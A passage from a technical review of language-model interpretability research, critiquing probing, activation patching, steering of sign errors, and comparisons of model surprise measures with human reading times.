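Researchers should remove the signal as well as add it, since steering alone doesn't show that the model relies on it. A probe is a poor guide to which features to change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness and found that the features best aligned with its direction aren't necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour. A larger change should generally have a larger effect, though the relationship need not be linear, given the activation plateaus described earlier.

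The range of values tested matters because a large enough change to a signal can produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a signal lies between −2 and 2 on ordinary text. If the output changes only when researchers set the signal to 10, they have learned how the model responds to an unusual state, but not what the signal normally does. Checking that each value is within its normal range isn't quite enough, since the combination of values can still be unusual, as in the subspace-patching illusion.

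Few studies identify both the components that produce a signal and the components that use it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does part of this by steering a model's confidence at different tokens. Steering worked at the last token of the answer, just after the answer, and at the colon before the model states its confidence, where the effect peaked in later layers (30 to 35). It did not work at the first answer token or at nearby control positions. This suggests that the model assesses its answer once the answer is complete, then moves that assessment to the position where it reports its confidence. The next step would be to find the attention heads that move the assessment.

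### A correct answer that the model doesn't give

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies "procedural hallucinations", in which the prompt contains the answer but the model writes something else. In the main task, the prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with long filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word 12 times. About 50 words could be the answer, so guessing would be right 2% of the time.

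The model's errors were either tokens outside the list of 50 possible answers or wrong words from that list. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 20.0% of the time, and 64.1% of its errors were wrong words from the list. On these wrong-word errors, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream recovered the right word with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with 0.083 at layer 18, about halfway up. In harder versions of the task, the final-layer accuracy fell to 0.390 with 512 filler tokens, and to 0.124 when one key received three values in turn and the question asked for the first.

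Karim and colleagues conclude that the model has the right answer but fails to route it to the output. They define routing efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{I(V; Y)}{I(V; H)}$$

where $V$ is the right word, $H$ is the final vector and $Y$ is the model's choice among the 50 words. The numerator is the mutual information between the right word and the model's choice, and the denominator is the information about the right word in the vector. From the accuracies, they estimate at least 0.45 nats for the choice and about 2.32 nats for the probe. These numbers don't establish the size of the gap. The 0.45 is a lower bound, so the model's choice could carry more information than that. The 2.32 comes only from error trials, and the paper itself treats it as a rough guide.

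To find where the routing fails, they patched activations from runs with random filler, which the model answered correctly, into runs that failed. In the instruct version of the model, patching the attention output at layer 33 raised the right word's lead over its competitor by 3.44 logits. Patching the MLP output at the last layer lowered the lead by 3.30. They interpret this to mean that late attention layers restore the right answer and late MLPs corrupt it.

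The MLP result doesn't support this explanation very well. Patching in the last MLP's output from a successful run made the failing run worse. So the last MLP suppresses the right word more when the model succeeds than when it fails, and something else must account for the failures.

A more basic objection is that the probe, rather than the model, may be selecting the answer. In the main task, the correct answer is always the word assigned to KEY1, so the probe only has to learn to read that word, while the model has to use the question to select it. The model's final vector might contain both "apple" and "banana" in different directions, with no indication of which one answers the question, and the probe could still succeed by reading the word assigned to KEY1. A better test would ask for KEY2 in half of the prompts and train one linear probe to recover whichever value is requested. A linear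 probe could not easily make that selection itself, so success would be good evidence that the model had made it.

The result is also less surprising because the probe reads the last layer. Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer, and the unembedding is also a linear map. The probe can succeed where the model fails only because training gave the probe different weights. If the right word is encoded along a direction that has little effect on the unembedding's output, there is no later layer that can use it.

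The main text and the appendix also differ on how the probe was trained. The main text describes training on the error trials, while the appendix describes training on half of all trials and testing on the errors. With 800 trials and about 50 words, even half of all trials is only about eight examples per word, so a score of 0.739 on new trials is fairly impressive. The probe clearly finds something, but it remains unclear whether that is an answer or a list of candidates.

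With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can therefore do the task when the information is close to the question. The result doesn't show that the final vector held the answer in the runs that failed.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap on yes/no questions about cause and effect. When the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, a probe sometimes recovered the answer that fit the evidence while the model gave the common-sense answer. The study set its chance level using two uninformative readouts of the same form as the probe, a stricter standard than one divided by the number of possible answers.

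### Sign errors that researchers can locate but not always reverse

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* starts from the model's output instead of a probe. It looks for the layers at which a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation, then tests whether changing those layers changes the sign. The tasks were determinants of 4-by-4 matrices and integration by parts. The five models were Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

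The researchers replayed each model's own solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure how far the written sign led the opposite sign. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 72% to 97% of the errors on determinants, depending on the model, and for 70% to 100% on integration by parts. For correct signs, the lead mostly peaked just as late, so the location of the peak shows where models write signs rather than where errors arise.

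They then tried several interventions. The main one used a direction $\hat d$ that separates minus from plus, and changed the output $m$ of a few late MLPs to

$$m - \alpha\,(m \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

The table shows the results for determinants at $\alpha = 3$, the largest strength.

| Model | Errors that peak in the last quarter | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs flipped | Correct plus signs flipped |
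|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |

The intervention worked in four of the five models, and its effect grew as $\alpha$ increased. On integration by parts, it flipped 37% to 81% of wrong minus signs in those four models but only 4% in Phi-4, even though Phi-4's errors were the most sharply located. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases across both tasks.

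Phi-4's late layers may still help write the sign, even though the intervention didn't flip it. On determinants, the model's median lead for the wrong sign was 17.8 logits, which makes that sign more than 50 million times as probable as the other. Replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. A stronger intervention, which also switched off some attention, lowered it considerably but still didn't flip the sign. Counting only flips misses these partial effects. When the researchers adjusted the strength for each case, they flipped about half of Phi-4's errors. The original intervention was therefore too weak to overcome a preference that many layers write together. As with self-repair, when only a few layers are changed, the others still support the preference.

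The paper suggests that models resist the intervention if their layers amplify whichever sign is already ahead, but not if their layers always push towards minus. Llama doesn't fit this well, because the paper classes its layer 79 as a pure amplifier, yet the intervention still flipped 81% of its wrong minus signs on integration by parts. Phi-4's large lead seems a simpler explanation for its resistance, though one resistant model isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

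Even the successful interventions didn't act specifically on errors. In Llama, the change that flipped 35% of wrong minus signs also flipped 95% of correct ones and left correct plus signs unchanged. The direction therefore represents the minus sign rather than the mistake. Patching in average activations from correct solutions repaired almost nothing, which fits this reading, because the layers seem to contain no error-specific signal for a patch to replace.

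The intervention multiplies the component along $\hat d$ by $1 - \alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the component disappears, at 2 it reverses, and at 3 it reverses and doubles in size. The results in the table therefore come from pushing the layers towards plus, not just from removing a push towards minus. Before treating these results as evidence about normal processing, we would want to know that the layers produce values of that size when the model writes a plus sign without intervention.

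### Agreement with human reading times

People read surprising words more slowly, so researchers often use reading times to evaluate quantities they measure in language models. Even if a quantity predicts reading times better than surprise alone does, the model may not process language in a similar way to people.

*The Depth of a Prediction* tests how deep in the network a word's surprise settles. If $s_i$ is the surprise that a tuned lens gives after layer $i$ of $L$, the resolution depth is

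$$D = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac12}{L}$$

A word's resolution depth is the average depth at which its surprise changes, weighted by the size of each change. In a three-layer model, for example, one word's surprise might start at 8 nats and be 4, 3 and 3 nats after successive layers, while another's might start at 8 and be 8, 7 and 3. Both end at 3 nats, but their resolution depths are 0.23 and 0.77.

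The study covered 81,957 words from eight collections of English reading data and ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. People spent longer reading words that resolved late, and the words after them, than equally surprising words that resolved early. Adding resolution depth improved the prediction of reading times by 0.00026 nats per word, about 2% of the improvement from surprise. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, and they found none in untrained networks.

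The effect was uneven across collections, with GPT-2's gain coming from one and Pythia's from another. When the researchers treated the eight collections as a sample of possible ones, the average gain was 0.07, which was not clearly different from zero. They suggest that the pooled result may arise because reading takes longer when a prediction needs more computation, or just because people's expectations resemble a mixture of the predictions at several layers. Only the first explanation links reading time to the effort of reaching a prediction.

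Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, measured a different kind of error. The method fits a straight line through the activations at the previous three words, extends it by one word and measures the distance to the actual activation. For a three-word window, this works out as

$$e_t = \left\| h_t - \tfrac13\,(4h_{t-1} + h_{t-2} - 2h_{t-3}) \right\|$$

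This extrapolation error is not a substitute for surprise. Their correlation on the Natural Stories collection was only 0.044 in GPT-2 Small and almost the same in two Pythia models. Words such as "and" and "that" were often predictable but still moved the activations in a new direction.

Surprise and extrapolation error both predicted reading times. Compared with words that were low on both, people took about 4% longer to read words with high surprise and low extrapolation error, and about 0.8% longer to read words with low surprise and high extrapolation error. Barenholtz nevertheless concludes that the model doesn't use the trajectory itself, because in layer 6, which the main analysis used, the direction of movement was almost unrelated to the direction one word later. This gives the conclusion some support, but in the last layer the direction persisted for at least three words, and nobody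 tested the conclusion by changing the activations. A more cautious conclusion is that extrapolation error can predict human behaviour whether or not the model uses it.

Models can also arrive at similar surprise values in different ways. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared small versions of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words and can use context on both sides, on sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. Measured with the logit lens, however, the probability of likely words rose gradually through Pythia's layers and jumped at the last layer in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The top-ranked tokens in Pythia's early layers were mostly fragments of code and punctuation, while GPT-2's were common words.

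Part of this difference may come from the logit lens. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens can decode real words even near the input. Pythia uses separate matrices, and its early layers could hold similar information that the lens can't decode. The comparison still shows that two models can have very similar outputs even when the lens gives very different results inside them.

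Predicting text better doesn't make a model more like people. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) compared 17 models on two sets of brain scans. Surprise values from larger models fitted the scans worse, as earlier studies had found for reading times. This is probably because larger models predict rare words better than people do.

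The main problem with human data is that they can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same output. Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every token, but one stores each token's surprise and uses it to adjust its confidence, while the other doesn't. Their surprise values would fit reading times equally well. Measures based on a model's internal states, such as resolution depth, could distinguish the two, but researchers calculate these measures outside the network, and no layer has to compute them. People and models also process the same text, so any measure that tracks a text property that slows people down will predict reading times to some extent.

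Errors in the data can go unnoticed for the same reason. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues point out that the original release of Natural Stories misaligned reading times and words by one position. More than 120 papers have cited the collection, and many reported that surprise fitted the data well. Such a shift is especially likely to distort analyses that try to separate the effect of surprise on a word's reading time from its effect on the next word's.

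### Does a model represent surprise and use it?

The best-studied case is Llama-3.1-70B, in which G. and Lindsey found activations that vary with how surprising the token just read was. We can ask each of the five questions about the claim that this model represents surprise and uses it.

The ordered curves from the probing experiments show that something can be decoded from the activations. A probe's accuracy on new documents would show how much of the variation in surprise the activations capture.

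The analysis has no baseline for word frequency or position, so simpler explanations are still possible. If a token's activations were nearly the same in contexts where it is likely and contexts where it is unlikely, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

The effect of steering on the entropy of the next prediction is the strongest evidence, because it varied with steering strength and had the expected sign. But it shows only that the surprise direction can influence the model's confidence. The case still lacks a test that removes this direction during ordinary reading.

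It is unclear whether the effect holds within the range of activations the model normally produces. Each push was half the distance from the overall average to a group average, but the researchers pushed at all 40 layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the distance were the same at every layer and no layer removed any of the change, the total at the last layer would be 20 times that distance. The real figure is probably much smaller, because later layers can shrink a disturbance. A comparison of how far steered and unsteered activations lie along the surprise direction at each layer would settle the question.

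Nobody has identified which components compute the signal or which ones use it. Researchers could look for the source by blocking attention to previous positions one layer at a time and seeing where the curve disappears. Entropy neurons plausibly use the signal, but if steering worked just as well with the normalisation scale held fixed, they could not be the main route by which it affects the output.

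The published evidence therefore only partly answers the third question. It supports the claim that Llama-3.1-70B contains a signal that varies with surprise and that intervening on this signal changes the model's confidence. It doesn't yet show that the signal is surprise itself, or that the model depends on it when nobody intervenes.
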